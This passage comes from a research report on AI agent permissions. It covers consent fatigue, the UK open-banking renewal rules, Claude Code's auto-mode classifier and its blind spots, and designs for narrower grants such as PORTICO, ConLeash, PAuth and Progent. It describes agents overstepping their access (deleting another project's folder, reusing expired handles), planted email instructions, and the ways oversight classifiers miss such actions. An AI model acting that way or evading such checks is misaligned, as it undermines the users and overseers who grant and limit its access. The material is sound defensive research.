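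The 261 boundary violations fit this question even less closely. In one, an image program lightened an Asian student's skin and gave her blue eyes when she asked for a more professional headshot. The program did something she hadn't asked for, but it did not gain access to any file or account. Wang and colleagues were studying how people's interactions with agents fail, so it made sense to group such cases together. To study permissions, someone would have to separate the cases where an agent used a resource from those where it only produced the wrong output.

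The search also missed cases. The researchers checked 280 of the 2,775 records that their search had passed over and found 23 that belonged in the collection. At that rate, the search missed about 228 in all, so the 695 in the collection are roughly three quarters of the relevant cases in the two databases. None of the 23 needed a new failure category, which suggests that the existing categories are reasonably complete.

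### Why nobody can calculate a rate

It would be useful to know how often an old permission leads to harm, but incident reports cannot provide that figure. Suppose agents carry out N tasks in which an old permission covers something new. Let p be the chance that such a task goes wrong, and d the chance that a failure ends up in a public database. The expected number of reports is then

N × p × d.

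Researchers can count the reports, but they don't know any of the three factors. Suppose all 44 cases of overextended authority were of this kind and came from ten million tasks. If one failure in a hundred became public, the failure rate would be 0.044%. If only one in ten thousand did, the rate would be 4.4%. The 44 reports are consistent with either rate, so Wang and colleagues say that their counts describe the documented record, not how common each failure is in use.

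Some kinds of failure are also much more likely to be reported than others. A deleted database is hard to miss, and its owner has reason to complain in public. An assistant that reads a confidential letter may leave no sign of it, and a company that does notice may deal with it privately. The lack of clear cases of growth by arrival is therefore weak evidence that they are rare, since they could be common but harmless or unnoticed.

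Trends in the collection are also hard to interpret. It covers 2016 to 2026, and most cases with highly autonomous agents come from the later years. But more people now use agents, the agents can do more, and journalists are more interested in their failures. Any of these changes could increase the number of reports even if each task had become safer.

Some reports also blame the wrong program. One developer publicly accused Claude Code of repeatedly wiping unsaved changes to a project, then kept looking and found that the cause was a tool the developer had built and left running. Outsiders can't check a report when the only evidence is a post that its author later deleted. The people who know the most about an incident often have a stake in the outcome. Crane had contacted lawyers before publishing, while Railway and Amazon were defending their own products.

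Better records would help even without a rate. Wang and colleagues point out that neither database records how many actions separated the last human input from the harm, whether there was a checkpoint, or whether anyone could undo the result. To identify growth by arrival, an investigator would also need to know when the user gave the permission and when the resource appeared. Platforms often have both dates, since they log when a user approves an application and when somebody creates a file.

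## What users understand, and what happens when they are asked again

Good logs could show that a user connected an assistant on 1 March and that the personnel letter arrived on 20 May, but not whether the user had expected later files to be included. Someone has to ask the user. Researchers have asked phone owners similar questions for more than a decade and found that many know little about what they have allowed. They could be asked again from time to time, but people who get many questions stop reading them, and some probably grant more than they otherwise would.

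### What people think they agreed to

In 2012, Android phones listed an application's permissions before installation, and users had to accept them all or go without the application. In *Android Permissions*, Felt and colleagues (2012) surveyed 308 Android users online and watched another 25 in a laboratory. Only 17% paid attention to the permissions during installation. Just 3% of survey respondents correctly answered all three questions about what particular permissions allowed.

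In *Android Permissions Remystified*, Wijesekera and colleagues (2015) studied how applications used permissions after installation. For a week, 36 people used phones with a modified version of Android that recorded each use of a permission. The researchers then reminded participants of particular accesses and asked whether they would have blocked them. At least 80% would have blocked at least one, and overall participants wanted to block more than a third. About three quarters of the recorded accesses happened while the application was not visible on the screen. The applications already had permission for these accesses, so accepting a permission in general was poor evidence that someone would accept each later use of it.

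The closest study to the case of an assistant connected through OAuth looked at third-party applications with access to Google accounts. In *Security and Privacy Perceptions of Third-Party Application Access for Google Accounts*, Balash and colleagues (2022) asked 432 people which applications they remembered connecting, and 52% recalled at least one. Of the 214 who took a second survey, which examined their actual accounts, 67% had at least one. After reviewing their connected applications, participants worried most about those that could see personal details such as an email address, and less about access to calendars, emails or stored files, which can reveal far more. The researchers suggest that people may extend their trust in Google to the applications that connect to it.

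### Studies of permissions for agents

In *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) recruited 205 people to train an imaginary assistant. For each type of data the assistant wanted to share with a tool, participants could always share it, share it this once, refuse this once or always refuse. A quarter of the permission questions included data that the tool did not need. Only 3% of participants never shared anything unnecessary, and none made the right choice for every type of data. When people wrongly believed that a tool needed something, they shared it about 78% of the time.

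The answers also depended on where the data was. In travel tasks, participants chose "always" in 43.9% of decisions about a calendar but only 17.8% of those about a cloud drive, which held data such as passport scans and visa records. In work tasks, they chose "always" in 22.6% of cloud drive decisions and "yes, but ask me next time" in 64.5%. This seems to count against a standing grant for the client folder. However, the study took about 18 minutes, and "ask me next time" was an easy choice because participants would never have to answer the later requests.

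Because people's choices were fairly consistent, Wu and colleagues could build a model that predicted them correctly 85.1% of the time. Without a record of a person's earlier decisions, its accuracy was 66.9%, and a record of one to four earlier queries added 10.8 percentage points. The model can also predict choices about new types of data, but a prediction about the personnel letter would first require knowing what kind of document the letter was.

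In *Comparing Human Oversight Strategies for Computer-Use Agents*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied how people supervise an agent once it has access. They had 48 participants try four ways of overseeing agents on live websites, which differed in how they divided work between person and agent and in how closely the person had to follow along. Agents took fewer problematic actions under the plan-based strategies, but those strategies did not help as much with stopping a problematic action once it was visible. Whether people stepped in depended partly on whether they could recognize that a risky moment needed their judgment.

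People can also work hard at checking and still miss the problem. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 participants ran tests and inspected an agent's output, but often did not obtain the one piece of evidence that would have exposed a hidden defect. They were about equally confident on every task, although they caught far more defects on some than on others. A user who reviews the assistant's work in June and feels satisfied may therefore have missed the letter.

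Some supervision happens before the agent starts. Dhanorkar and Passi (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 experienced developers, who set limits in advance and planned jointly with the agent, as well as watching it work and reviewing the results. It is less clear how far ordinary users would do the same. *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026) collected 365 responses about what people would do after an agent failed them. People who had only imagined the failure were more likely to propose changing the agent's permissions, while those who had experienced one tended to rewrite their instructions or check more by hand.

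None of these results shows what people want to happen to files or contacts added after they give permission, and no one seems to have asked users of AI agents directly. Wijesekera and colleagues came closest. They asked about later uses of an old approval, but did not compare data that existed at the time of the approval with data that arrived afterwards. A purely hypothetical question would not be enough, given how much the answers in *Babysitting AI Agents* depended on experience. Researchers would do better to show people real items from their own folders and ask about each one, without first saying which are new.

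### What repeated asking does

Consent fatigue is the loss of attention that comes from answering many similar requests. *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review*, by Gomes and McPeak for the code editor Cursor, says that people stop reading carefully after enough prompts. Most of the available figures come from Claude Code. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of its permission prompts. Anthropic's earlier post, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, gave the figure as 93%.

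If 97 commands in 100 are harmless, a perfect reviewer would approve 97, so a high approval rate does not prove that people are careless. To find out whether people notice a bad command, Anthropic had a research company hire 1,053 professional testers for a coding study. Partway through each session, the software replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. (Nothing dangerous ran if the tester approved it.) Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused.

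Testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The drop suggests fatigue, though the people who reached 50 prompts may have differed from the rest, for example by clicking faster. Because they were working in a test environment, the testers had less to lose than programmers working on their own projects, but they also knew that somebody was evaluating them, which might have made them more careful than usual.

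The other response to too many questions is to switch them off. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written at least one rule that let shell commands run without a prompt, and Anthropic says this share was growing by roughly five percentage points every five weeks. It adds that 5% allow any shell command and another 43% allow an interpreter such as Python, which is nearly as permissive. It is unclear from the post whether these two figures are shares of all active users or only of those with rules. Sixty-two percent of users had at some point either bypassed the permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands. A quarter of interactive sessions began with the checks bypassed.

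Users also rely more on automatic approval as they gain experience. New users automatically approve everything Claude Code does in about 20% of sessions, and users with roughly 750 sessions do so in more than 40%, according to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*. Experienced users also interrupt the agent more often, in 9% of its turns compared with 5% for new users. They may be replacing approval in advance with watching and stepping in. That works when mistakes are slow or reversible, but Yue told OpenClaw to stop three times and still lost the emails.

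Growing trust is one explanation for the rise in automatic approval. Another is that some people wanted this setting all along but took a while to find it, a possibility mentioned in Anthropic's report, which The Greek Courier's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reproduces. Claude Code originally asked about every action by default.

Asking more often can lead users to grant broader permission. Suppose the assistant may open only the files on a list, and asks about each new file in the client folder. The user approves nine invoices one by one, then at the tenth file picks "always allow this folder" to stop the questions. When the personnel letter arrives, the assistant opens it without asking. If it had asked less often, the user might have kept the list. *Options, Not Clicks* (Li, Khabra and colleagues, 2026) describes the same pattern in agents that use MCP tools, where tired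 users choose a permanent approval that later covers much more serious actions.

This account is plausible. Anthropic says that its customer Gusto adopted automated review because prompts were pushing engineers toward bypassing the checks entirely. A proper test would randomly assign users to get more or fewer prompts and count the broad grants in each group.

People do engage with some questions. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans the agent presents for approval, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. Plans appear less often and describe the work in terms users care about, although users may reject a plan simply because they want a different design. Together with Chen and colleagues' results, this suggests that users would think more about one question on what the assistant intends to do with a folder than about 25 questions on files.

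### Ninety days in UK banking

Agents are too new for anyone to know what happens when users have to renew a permission every few months, but banking has a longer record. Under the UK's open banking system, a customer can let an outside firm, such as a budgeting or accounting service, read their bank account. Originally, the customer had to log in to the bank again at least every 90 days to keep the connection active. Each login required strong customer authentication, which means proving one's identity in two independent ways, such as with a password and a phone.

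The rule was meant to make customers reconsider whether they still wanted to share their data. *Reducing the negative impact of 90 days re-authentication*, a paper from Open Banking, the body that ran the system, quotes the UK regulator, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), giving that reason. But the rule also made customers prove their identity again, which was much more trouble than confirming that they still wanted to share. Someone with accounts at three banks and one budgeting service had to log in to their banks about 12 times a year.

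Many customers dropped out. One provider told Open Banking that it lost about 13% of its active customers every 90 days. At that rate, about 57% of the original customers would remain after a year (0.87⁴ ≈ 0.57). The same provider found about 30% of its customer connections broken compared with screen scraping, an older method with no 90-day renewal. A strict rule for one channel thus gives firms a reason to prefer a less controlled one, much as a browser agent can get around OAuth scopes.

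Other estimates were higher. According to Finextra's *FCA boosts open banking by removing 3 month re-authentication requirement*, a trade association told the FCA that firms were losing 20% to 40% of customers at the 90-day mark. The Paypers' *The detrimental impact of SCA and 90-day reauthentication* gives a range of 13% to 65%, depending on the type of business. All these figures come from an industry that wanted the rule removed, so the highest may not be typical.

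The Paypers also describes one provider at which 32.7% of users had not renewed after day 90. More than half of that group, or over 16% of all users, logged in to the service later, so the rule had apparently cut off people who still wanted it. The rest, up to 16% of all users, may have finished with the service, and for them the lapse did what the regulator intended. The provider can't tell from a missed renewal which group a customer belongs to.

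A permission that lapses when it shouldn't can cause considerable harm. In one of Open Banking's examples, nobody renews the connection in time, so a business's accountant loses access to its bank data and files a tax return late. The user with the client folder could have the same problem with the annual accounts.

In November 2021 the FCA changed the rule. Duncan (2021) reports in *FCA 90-day rule change 'huge win' for Open Banking industry* that the FCA's policy statement called the old requirement "onerous". Banks could stop demanding a new login every 90 days, but the outside firm still had to ask the customer every three months to confirm consent. FCA's *PS21/19* (2021) gave firms four months after the rules took effect to start asking. Customers could now answer in the service they were already using, and were asked only whether they wanted to continue.

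The Financial Services Consumer Panel (2021), which advises the FCA on behalf of consumers, had argued for keeping re-authentication but extending the period to perhaps six months or a year. It accepted that 90 days was too cumbersome for many people, but it considered some friction desirable and pointed out that a lapse protects customers who are inactive or less confident with technology. It also wanted banks to remind customers every 90 days what they had agreed to and how to withdraw. If the customer does nothing, access continues after a reminder but ends after a renewal question. The European Banking Authority, the EU's regulator, also proposed a longer interval, of 180 days, according to Vixio's *Is The End Nigh For 90-Day SCA?*.

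In 2026, after the British change, an industry representative quoted in Credit Connect's *FCA outlines new open finance measures* was still calling for a review of the 90-day rule because it drives customers away. The government has also committed to revoking the strong authentication provisions so that the FCA can write more flexible ones. *Modernising Payment Services Regulation Consultation* (2026) explains that the existing standards reduced fraud but created too much friction for customers. Without drop-out figures from before and after the 2021 change, it is hard to say how many customers were lost because of the bank login and how many because they had to answer at all.

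### Access that ends because nobody uses it

Since version 11, released in 2020, Android has removed sensitive permissions, such as access to contacts or the microphone, from applications that the owner has not used for a few months. Google later extended this to phones running versions as old as Android 6. The phone notifies the owner after removing the permissions, and the application has to request them again if the owner returns to it. The owner can exempt an application.

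This causes almost no interruptions, because an owner who never opens the application again never sees a question. It also avoids much of the trouble with the 90-day rule, since active customers keep their access. The feature's wide use shows that people can tolerate it, but not how much misuse it prevents.

Copying the method for AI agents would be harder. Android checks whether the owner uses the application, not whether the application uses each permission. An assistant that the user talks to every day would never count as unused, even if it had not needed the bank login since April. A harness would have to track each grant separately. It would also have to check whether each use serves the user's purposes, because an assistant that indexes the client folder every night uses that grant constantly, even if the user no longer needs it to. Some legitimate grants also sit idle for long periods,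 such as permission to read last year's tax papers, which may be useful only once a year.

### Four occasions for asking again

A harness could prompt the user for permission again when a date passes, when a grant has been unused for some time, when a new kind of resource appears, or when the assistant is about to do something hard to undo. These prompts differ in how much they burden the user and in which problems they catch. In a hypothetical example, the assistant has three grants (the folder, the contacts and the bank login) from 1 March to 1 June, uses all three regularly and sends 20 emails.

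| Occasion for asking | Questions in three months | Would the user hear before the assistant reads the letter? |
|---|---|---|
| 90 days pass | 3, one for each grant | No, the questions come on 30 May |
| A grant lies unused | 0 | No |
| A new kind of resource appears | 2, for the letter and the second bank account | Yes, if the software can tell that the letter is different |
| An action is hard to undo | 20, one for each email | No, unless reading the letter counts as such an action |

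Asking about every new resource would take 34 questions.

Expiry dates have the most evidence behind them, and it is mixed. They limit how long a forgotten grant can last, and nobody has to judge what has changed. But they don't respond to events in the folder. In this example, the letter arrives on 20 May, and the assistant has had it for ten days when the user is asked again. The banking figures also show that many people fail to answer even when they want the service.

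Asking users again after a permission has gone unused is less burdensome, and it mainly guards against growth by persistence. It might have protected businesses that had connected Drift and then abandoned it, but not those still using it when thieves stole the tokens.

Wu and colleagues provide indirect evidence about new kinds of resource. In entertainment and smart-home tasks, about 85% of participants either allowed everything or refused everything, so one answer per area would serve most of them well. In shopping, finance and travel, only 32% to 44% were that consistent. One question about music services is therefore probably enough, but "finance" is too broad a category for a single question. Li and colleagues built ConLeash, a system that asks again when a request crosses a boundary the user approved earlier. Of the 16 people who tried it, 15 preferred it to ordinary prompts.

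The hard part is recognizing the boundary without opening the file. A label from the filing system, such as the author or department, may be wrong, but using even a rough one would be better than asking the user about all 25 files.

Asking the user before irreversible actions is meant to prevent the worst damage, and it would have given Crane a chance to save the PocketOS database. Still, 86% of Anthropic's testers approved a clearly dangerous command when they were shown one. A warning that looks like the previous 50 prompts is easy to miss, so these questions have to be rare and look different. If the assistant asks before each of the 20 emails, the user will soon approve those by habit too. Sometimes the designer can make the action reversible instead, for example by holding deletions for 48 hours as Railway now does, which makes the question much less important.

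Reading is an awkward case, because harnesses usually treat it as safe although nobody can undo it.

### Letting an automated reviewer decide

A harness can also reduce the number of questions by having a second model answer most of them. Claude Code does this in auto mode, which Anthropic made the default for new sessions on several plans in August 2026. Actions pass through up to three stages:

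1. The harness allows tools that only read, such as opening or searching files, along with anything that the user's narrower rules permit. It ignores very broad rules, such as one for all Python programs, while auto mode is on.
2. It allows edits inside the project folder, because the user can review and reverse them.
3. A separate model, the classifier, reviews everything else. A quick check flags anything suspicious, and a slower one then reasons about the flagged actions.

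If the classifier blocks an action, the agent looks for another way or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the harness goes back to manual approval.

The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions, but not the agent's explanations or the contents of files and web pages, so neither the agent's arguments nor an outsider's can affect its decision. Suppose a client's email asks for the personnel letter and the assistant tries to attach it to a reply. The classifier doesn't receive the client's email, and the user never asked for the letter to be sent, which is a good reason to block the reply.

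The strongest evidence in favor is the study with 1,053 testers, where the classifier reviewed the same dangerous commands as the testers and blocked 937 of them (89%). Anthropic's totals are enough to calculate how often the testers and the classifier agreed.

| | Tester refused | Tester approved |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier blocked | 137 | 800 |
| Classifier allowed | 6 | 110 |

Adding the tester's judgment to the classifier's would have caught only six more commands. The classifier's catch rate stayed the same however long the session lasted. In 10,000 real actions by Anthropic's employees, the classifier wrongly blocked only 0.4% of the harmless ones.

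Anthropic also examined real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. This comparison is weaker, because users chose their own mode and may have used manual approval for riskier work. A model graded the harm. Anthropic sells the product and has a commercial interest in agents that run for hours without stopping.

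The main argument against is that the classifier does worst at the judgment a standing grant most needs. In a set of 52 real actions in which Claude had gone beyond what an employee wanted, it missed 17%. (With so few cases, the true rate could be from about 9% to 30%.) In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented. In one, a user had said "clean up the PR" (a proposed set of code changes), and the classifier took this as permission to overwrite the project's history. In others, it relied too much on the user's approval of a similar action earlier. Anthropic tried to fix this by rewording the classifier's instructions, but every fix it found did more harm than good.

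As Anthropic describes it, auto mode would not stop the assistant from opening the personnel letter, because file reads never go to the classifier. It offers protection only once the assistant tries to do something with what it has read.

Li and colleagues object that a model's decisions are opaque, can vary from one occasion to the next, and are hard to adapt to a particular user's wishes. Nobody can list in advance what a classifier will allow, whereas a user can predict what a rule allows by reading it. An update to the model may also change what is allowed, as with Cline's setting for safe commands. Auto mode partly addresses this by letting users and administrators add fixed prohibitions that the classifier cannot override.

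Whether the trade-off is worthwhile depends on what the user would otherwise do. Anthropic calls auto mode a substantial improvement for people who had turned the prompts off, but arguably a step backward for someone who reads every prompt. Anthropic still advises users to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

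## Trials of narrower grants

Auto mode reviews the actions of an agent that already has broad access. Several research groups have instead given an agent less access from the start, then measured how much work it still finishes and how often it has to stop and ask. One design ties access to a step of the job, another to a region the user has approved, and others to the wording of the task or the permissions it needs.

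### Access for one step of a job

A coding agent may need a file for only a few minutes of a long job, but many harnesses let it access the file until the job ends. *Lingering Authority* (Santos-Grueiro, June 2026) describes this leftover access as a gap in how agents get their permissions. In this report's terms, it is growth by persistence within a single task. The paper presents PORTICO, a program that sits between a coding agent and its tools.

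PORTICO uses a contract written before the agent starts. The contract lists what the agent may use from the beginning, what it may request later, which events end each later grant and what is always forbidden. In the main example, the agent must carry an optional timeout setting from one file of a program, `src/api.py`, into another, `src/serialization.py`.

1. Start: the agent can use the API file, the test file that goes with it and the command that runs the test.
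2. Refusal: the agent tries to read some packaging notes. The contract forbids this, so PORTICO refuses.
3. Request: the agent asks for the serialization file. The contract has a rule for this request, so PORTICO approves it without asking the user.
4. Grant: PORTICO issues handles for reading and editing the file and adds them to the options the agent sees at its next step.
5. Use: the agent reads and edits the file through these handles.
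6. Closure: the tests pass. PORTICO cancels the handles and removes them from the agent's options.
7. Refused reuse: the agent tries an old handle again, and PORTICO rejects it before anything happens to the file.

A handle is a capability that works for one task and one period. After the handle closes, the agent may still remember the file's name, but the name alone is useless because the tools accept only open handles.

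The agent also can't decide when its access ends. To determine whether a subgoal is complete, PORTICO accepts the result of a test that it ran itself, a signal from the workflow software, or a decision by a logged-in person. It ignores the model's own claims about completion, so a model can't keep a file open by claiming that it is still working.

To isolate the effect of withdrawing access, Santos-Grueiro compared PORTICO with a copy that granted the same access at the same moments but never withdrew it. Both versions completed the work in all 10 runs and stayed within the contract. When the agent then tried to reread a file after closure, PORTICO rejected all 10 attempts and the copy allowed all 10. In six further cases, a live model tried to change files, alter version-control data or contact outside servers through an expired handle. PORTICO stopped all six attempts and the copy stopped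 none.

These samples are small, and Santos-Grueiro treats repeated runs of one scenario as a check on reproducibility, not as independent evidence. The result also follows almost directly from the design, since a system that never withdraws access would not be expected to block its reuse. The trial is good evidence that the mechanism works, but it doesn't show how often an agent would try to reuse old access on its own, because in the live cases the researchers planted an instruction that told the model to do so.

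Withdrawing permissions made the agent less likely to finish its task. In 185 runs of 37 coding tasks, the agent finished 161 (87%) with PORTICO and 180 (97%) with a fixed list of allowed tools and paths. It strayed outside the task in about 8% of runs with the fixed list and in none with PORTICO. The same contracts set the limits and scored the results, so PORTICO's perfect score is weaker evidence than it seems. A version that never granted anything beyond the starting set finished only 21% of runs, so most of the useful work depended on the agent being able to request more permissions.

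On 14 tasks in real software projects, every version finished every task without a forbidden action, even the one with full access. But in a supplementary set of 42 combinations of task and model, PORTICO finished 31, while a version that didn't withdraw grants finished all 42. Some contracts closed a grant too early or offered no way to reopen it, and some models didn't request a new one.

PORTICO refuses expired options and also hides them from the agent. A version that left a broad set of options visible was equally safe, but the software had to block 84 of the agent's proposals, compared with 67 under PORTICO. In another set of tasks, the version with visible options had fewer blocked proposals, 39 compared with 48 under PORTICO, so hiding the options may not matter much.

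### Access within an approved region

ConLeash, the consent system that Li and colleagues presented in May 2026, checks each tool call instead of waiting for a subgoal to end. It describes a call by four properties: where the data comes from, where it goes, whether it is sensitive, and what the call does, such as reading, writing or deleting. Each approval covers a region defined by these properties, and a new call runs without asking the user only if all four of its properties lie inside an approved region.

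Write a call as φ = (i, o, s, E), for input location, output location, sensitivity and effects, and an approved region as φ′ = (i′, o′, s′, E′). The call passes if

i ⊑ i′, o ⊑ o′, s ⊑ s′ and E ⊆ E′,

where ⊑ means "is no broader than". A single file is no broader than its folder, for example, and the folder is no broader than the whole disk.

Suppose an agent wants to search `/project/sales/` for prices, and the user chooses the option that allows searches anywhere in that folder. Two later searches then get different answers:

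| Property | Approved region | Search of `/project/sales/` | Search of `/home/` |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input location | The sales folder | Inside | Outside |
| Output location | The agent's own working context | Inside | Inside |
| Sensitivity | Ordinary data | Inside | Inside |
| Effect | Reading | Inside | Inside |
| Result | | The search runs | ConLeash asks the user |

An ordinary "always allow" for the search tool would have permitted both. The user can also write prohibitions in plain language, such as never sending files from outside the project to outsiders. ConLeash turns these into rules that no later approval overrides. It also tracks sensitive data through some changes of form, so compressing a secret file before emailing it doesn't get around such a rule.

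Li and colleagues tested ConLeash on 984 sequences containing 3,538 tool calls. It let 98.3% of the harmless calls through without asking for permission and caught 99.4% of those that went too far. A language model wrote the sequences from descriptions of 13 sets of tools, and the researchers obtained the correct answers by simulating ConLeash's own consent procedure. The figures therefore show how reliably the software follows its rules, but not whether users would draw the same regions.

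The researchers also replayed 50 real work sessions from six developers at two companies. By their definition, 291 of the 1,435 tool calls crossed a boundary, and ConLeash found 278 of them (95.5%). If each of those had led to a separate question, developers would have had five or six per session on average. Claude Code's auto mode stopped only six of the 291, because it looks for dangerous actions and has no record of what the user approved earlier. In one session, an agent that had been working in project A deleted a folder in project B. ConLeash flagged the deletion, but auto mode allowed it as an ordinary local file operation.

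In the study with 16 people, participants did three tasks with ConLeash and three with ordinary prompts. They chose a lasting approval in 46.3% of their decisions with ConLeash and 13.3% with ordinary prompts. Li and colleagues count this as a gain for security, since each lasting approval covered a limited region instead of a whole tool. But a one-time approval creates no standing grant, so people who would otherwise have chosen one ended up with more standing grants. The researchers reply that clicking "allow once" is less cautious than it seems, because only three of the 16 usually read prompts carefully. ConLeash let 41.9% of calls through under earlier approvals, so participants didn't have to decide on those calls.

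ConLeash can also turn a list of approved files into a description. If the user gives lasting approval for two files in one folder, the software can merge the approvals into a rule for the whole folder, which the user can choose in the interface. The broader rule saves the user a question about the next file, but it also covers every file later added to the folder, if that file counts as ordinary data.

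Comparing a call with the approved regions takes 8.2 milliseconds, but a language model must first work out the four properties, which takes 4.69 seconds. Opening 25 new files one at a time would therefore take almost two minutes longer. Li and colleagues expect to avoid most of the delay by preparing and storing classifications in advance.

### Access for one task

PORTICO and ConLeash both limit which resources an agent can use, but a permitted tool can still do the wrong thing with a permitted resource. For example, an assistant permitted to make payments might pay the right person too much. Sharma, Jiang and colleagues (2026) propose in *Beyond OAuth* that the service itself check every detail of a request against the user's task. In their design, PAuth, the task replaces the OAuth scope as the basis for permission.

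In their example, a user wants a quarter of a Citi credit card balance paid from a Chase account, but only if the balance is above $1,000. PAuth handles the task as follows:

1. The user signs the text of the task, and the software sends it to both banks.
2. At each bank, a language model translates the task into a short program. Ordinary software then extracts the request that the bank should expect. Chase should expect a payment to Citi of one quarter of the balance, provided that the balance is above $1,000.
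3. The agent asks Citi for the balance. Citi returns $1,200, together with a signed record of where the number came from.
4. The agent asks Chase to pay $300 and passes on the signed record. Chase verifies Citi's signature, checks that 1,200 is more than 1,000, calculates 1,200 / 4 = 300 and makes the payment.
5. If the agent asks for $301, or names another recipient, Chase asks the user before doing anything.

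The agent can't forge the balance because it doesn't have Citi's signing key. PAuth also leaves no standing permission to make other transfers next month. But the service must keep separate sessions apart, or the agent could repeat a payment it was once allowed to make.

Sharma and colleagues tested PAuth on 100 tasks, most of them from AgentDojo, a benchmark of office, banking and travel jobs. They also constructed 634 requests that departed from the tasks, for instance by changing a recipient or skipping a condition. PAuth let none of these through without asking the user. With the original wording, 71 tasks ran without PAuth asking the user anything. The other 29 were vague about something or required the agent to look something up, such as a colleague's details in an earlier message. After the researchers wrote the missing details into those tasks, all 100 ran without interruption.

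Suppose a task ends with sending the balance to the third email address in a contacts file. The mail service can't predict the address from the task's text, so it would prompt the user about the message. The agent can avoid this prompt by first looking up the address, putting it in the task and highlighting it for the user to confirm. The user still has to answer a question, but does so before the work starts and can see the address in context.

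The translation costs between 0.2 and 3.8 cents per task, depending on the model, and each service has to do its own translation. The loss of privacy is a bigger drawback. Under PAuth, Chase sees the whole task, including any part that concerns somebody else, rather than just a payment request as it would under OAuth. Sharma and colleagues consider this unavoidable if the service is to check the agent's work. Services would also have to install the new software, unless an organization ran a trusted intermediary that held the OAuth tokens and performed the checks itself.

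Shi, He and colleagues (2025), in *Progent*, also start from the task, but their software sits beside the agent and needs no cooperation from the services. A language model reads the task and writes rules about which tools the agent may use and with what details. As the agent learns more, the model proposes changes to the rules. If A(P) is the set of calls that the current rules P allow, a new set of rules P′ takes effect automatically only when

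A(P′) ⊆ A(P).

A program for solving logical formulas makes this comparison, so a persuasive email can't affect it. The rules can be narrowed without approval, but any other change needs it. This resembles Zhang and Zhang's fixed ceiling, except that Progent lets an approver raise the limit during the task.

For example, a user asks the agent to carry out the to-do list in an email from Alice. At first the rules allow only a search for that email. One item on the list is to post a summary of recent emails on Slack, a workplace chat service, so the model proposes letting the agent read emails and post messages. This expands the rules, so it needs approval. When the agent learns the user's Slack name, the model narrows the posting rule to that name, and this change takes effect immediately. One of the recent emails contains a planted instruction to forward the inbox to a stranger. Allowing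 this would expand the rules again, and the approver could refuse.

Progent reduced the share of planted attacks that succeeded from 39.9% to 1.0% on the AgentDojo benchmark, and from 70.3% to 3.9% on ASB, a similar benchmark. The agents finished about as much legitimate work as they did without Progent. The setup accepted every proposed expansion, so these results don't depend on a careful user. Only 6% of the rule changes in the AgentDojo tests were expansions, which suggests that a user who reviewed them would see few questions. When a person reviewed the initial rules and each expansion, no attack succeeded.

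Most of the tests used GPT-4o, a model from 2024, and newer models resist planted orders better on their own. With Claude Sonnet 4, 6.8% of the attacks succeeded without Progent and 0.5% with it. More importantly, the tests measured only protection against outsiders. An agent that archives Emily's emails because it misread an honest request might stay within its rules, particularly if the model that wrote the rules misread the request in the same way.

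According to Li and colleagues, MiniScope, another 2025 design, works out which permissions contain others and uses this to enforce least privilege automatically. It can pick a smaller permission where an agent might have received a larger one. They add that MiniScope, unlike ConLeash, does not follow data from one step to the next.

### The letter, the new contact and the second account

The job that the user gave the assistant in March ended in April, and the personnel letter arrived on 20 May. Under PORTICO, the March grant would have closed with the job, so no grant would have covered the letter. PAuth and Progent would also have tied the March access to the March task. Withdrawing access on time therefore defends against growth by arrival as well as growth by persistence. ConLeash's approvals have no end date, and its rules can't yet express a limit such as "allow for today".

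A new job in June is a harder test. Suppose the user asks the assistant to start next year's accounts from the new papers in the client folder and email the total to the client's new accountant, who is one of the eight new contacts. While working, the assistant tries to open all 25 new files and look at the second account, which the user shares with a spouse. For ConLeash, suppose also that the user had already approved reading the folder, writing to the 12 old contacts and viewing the first account. None of the trials included such a case, so the following answers are inferences from each design's rules.

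| Design | Personnel letter | New contact | Second account | Questions for the user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PORTICO | Readable until the job closes, if the contract names the folder | Refused unless the contract provides for it | Refused unless the contract provides for it | None, once somebody has written the contract |
| ConLeash | Readable unless the software labels it sensitive | Asks | Asks | 2, or 3 if it labels the letter sensitive |
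| PAuth | Readable without another question only if the user leaves it in the confirmed task | The user confirms the address with the task | Asks | 2 |
| Progent | Readable if the rules allow the agent to read the folder | Asks, because the address widens the rules | Visible if the general rules cover balances, otherwise asks | 1 or 2 |

Asking separately about every file, the contact and the account would take 27 questions, so all four designs save the user a lot of trouble, though in different ways. PAuth's single confirmation could include a list of 25 file names, which would take longer to read than an ordinary prompt. PORTICO asks nothing during the job, but the email won't go out unless somebody has anticipated the new accountant.

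Whether Progent lets the agent read the letter depends on which tools are allowed by default. In the AgentDojo tests, the researchers allowed all read-only tools that they considered non-sensitive, since agents need them to plan their work. If file reading is one of these tools, the agent can read the letter from the start. A stricter setup would allow file reading only under rules derived from the task, but "the new papers in the client folder" could easily produce a rule that covers the whole folder.

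MiniScope could restrict an assistant only as finely as each service divides its permissions. If the assistant had `gmail.send`, for example, MiniScope could not stop it from writing to the new accountant.

The table's entry for the new account is also less certain than it appears. If the bank's tool returns one account at a time, ConLeash can detect that the assistant is requesting a new one. If a single request returns every account under the login, the June request looks the same as the March one and returns the second balance along with the first.

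### Who draws the boundary

All these designs reliably enforce a boundary once it exists, but someone still has to write the contract, describe the task or classify the data. If that person makes a mistake, the design enforces the wrong boundary.

Santos-Grueiro tested this by altering the contract for the timeout job. Without the rule for the serialization file, the agent couldn't finish. When the file was open from the start, there was no temporary grant to withdraw. When the contract allowed access to the wrong notes, PORTICO let the agent read them. On the concern about contracts, the paper reports that eight templates covered all 70 controlled tasks and recovered 35 of 36 contract structures on tasks held back for testing. That makes contracts for similar coding jobs look manageable, but Santos-Grueiro did not measure how long a contract takes to write or whether two people would write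 the same one.

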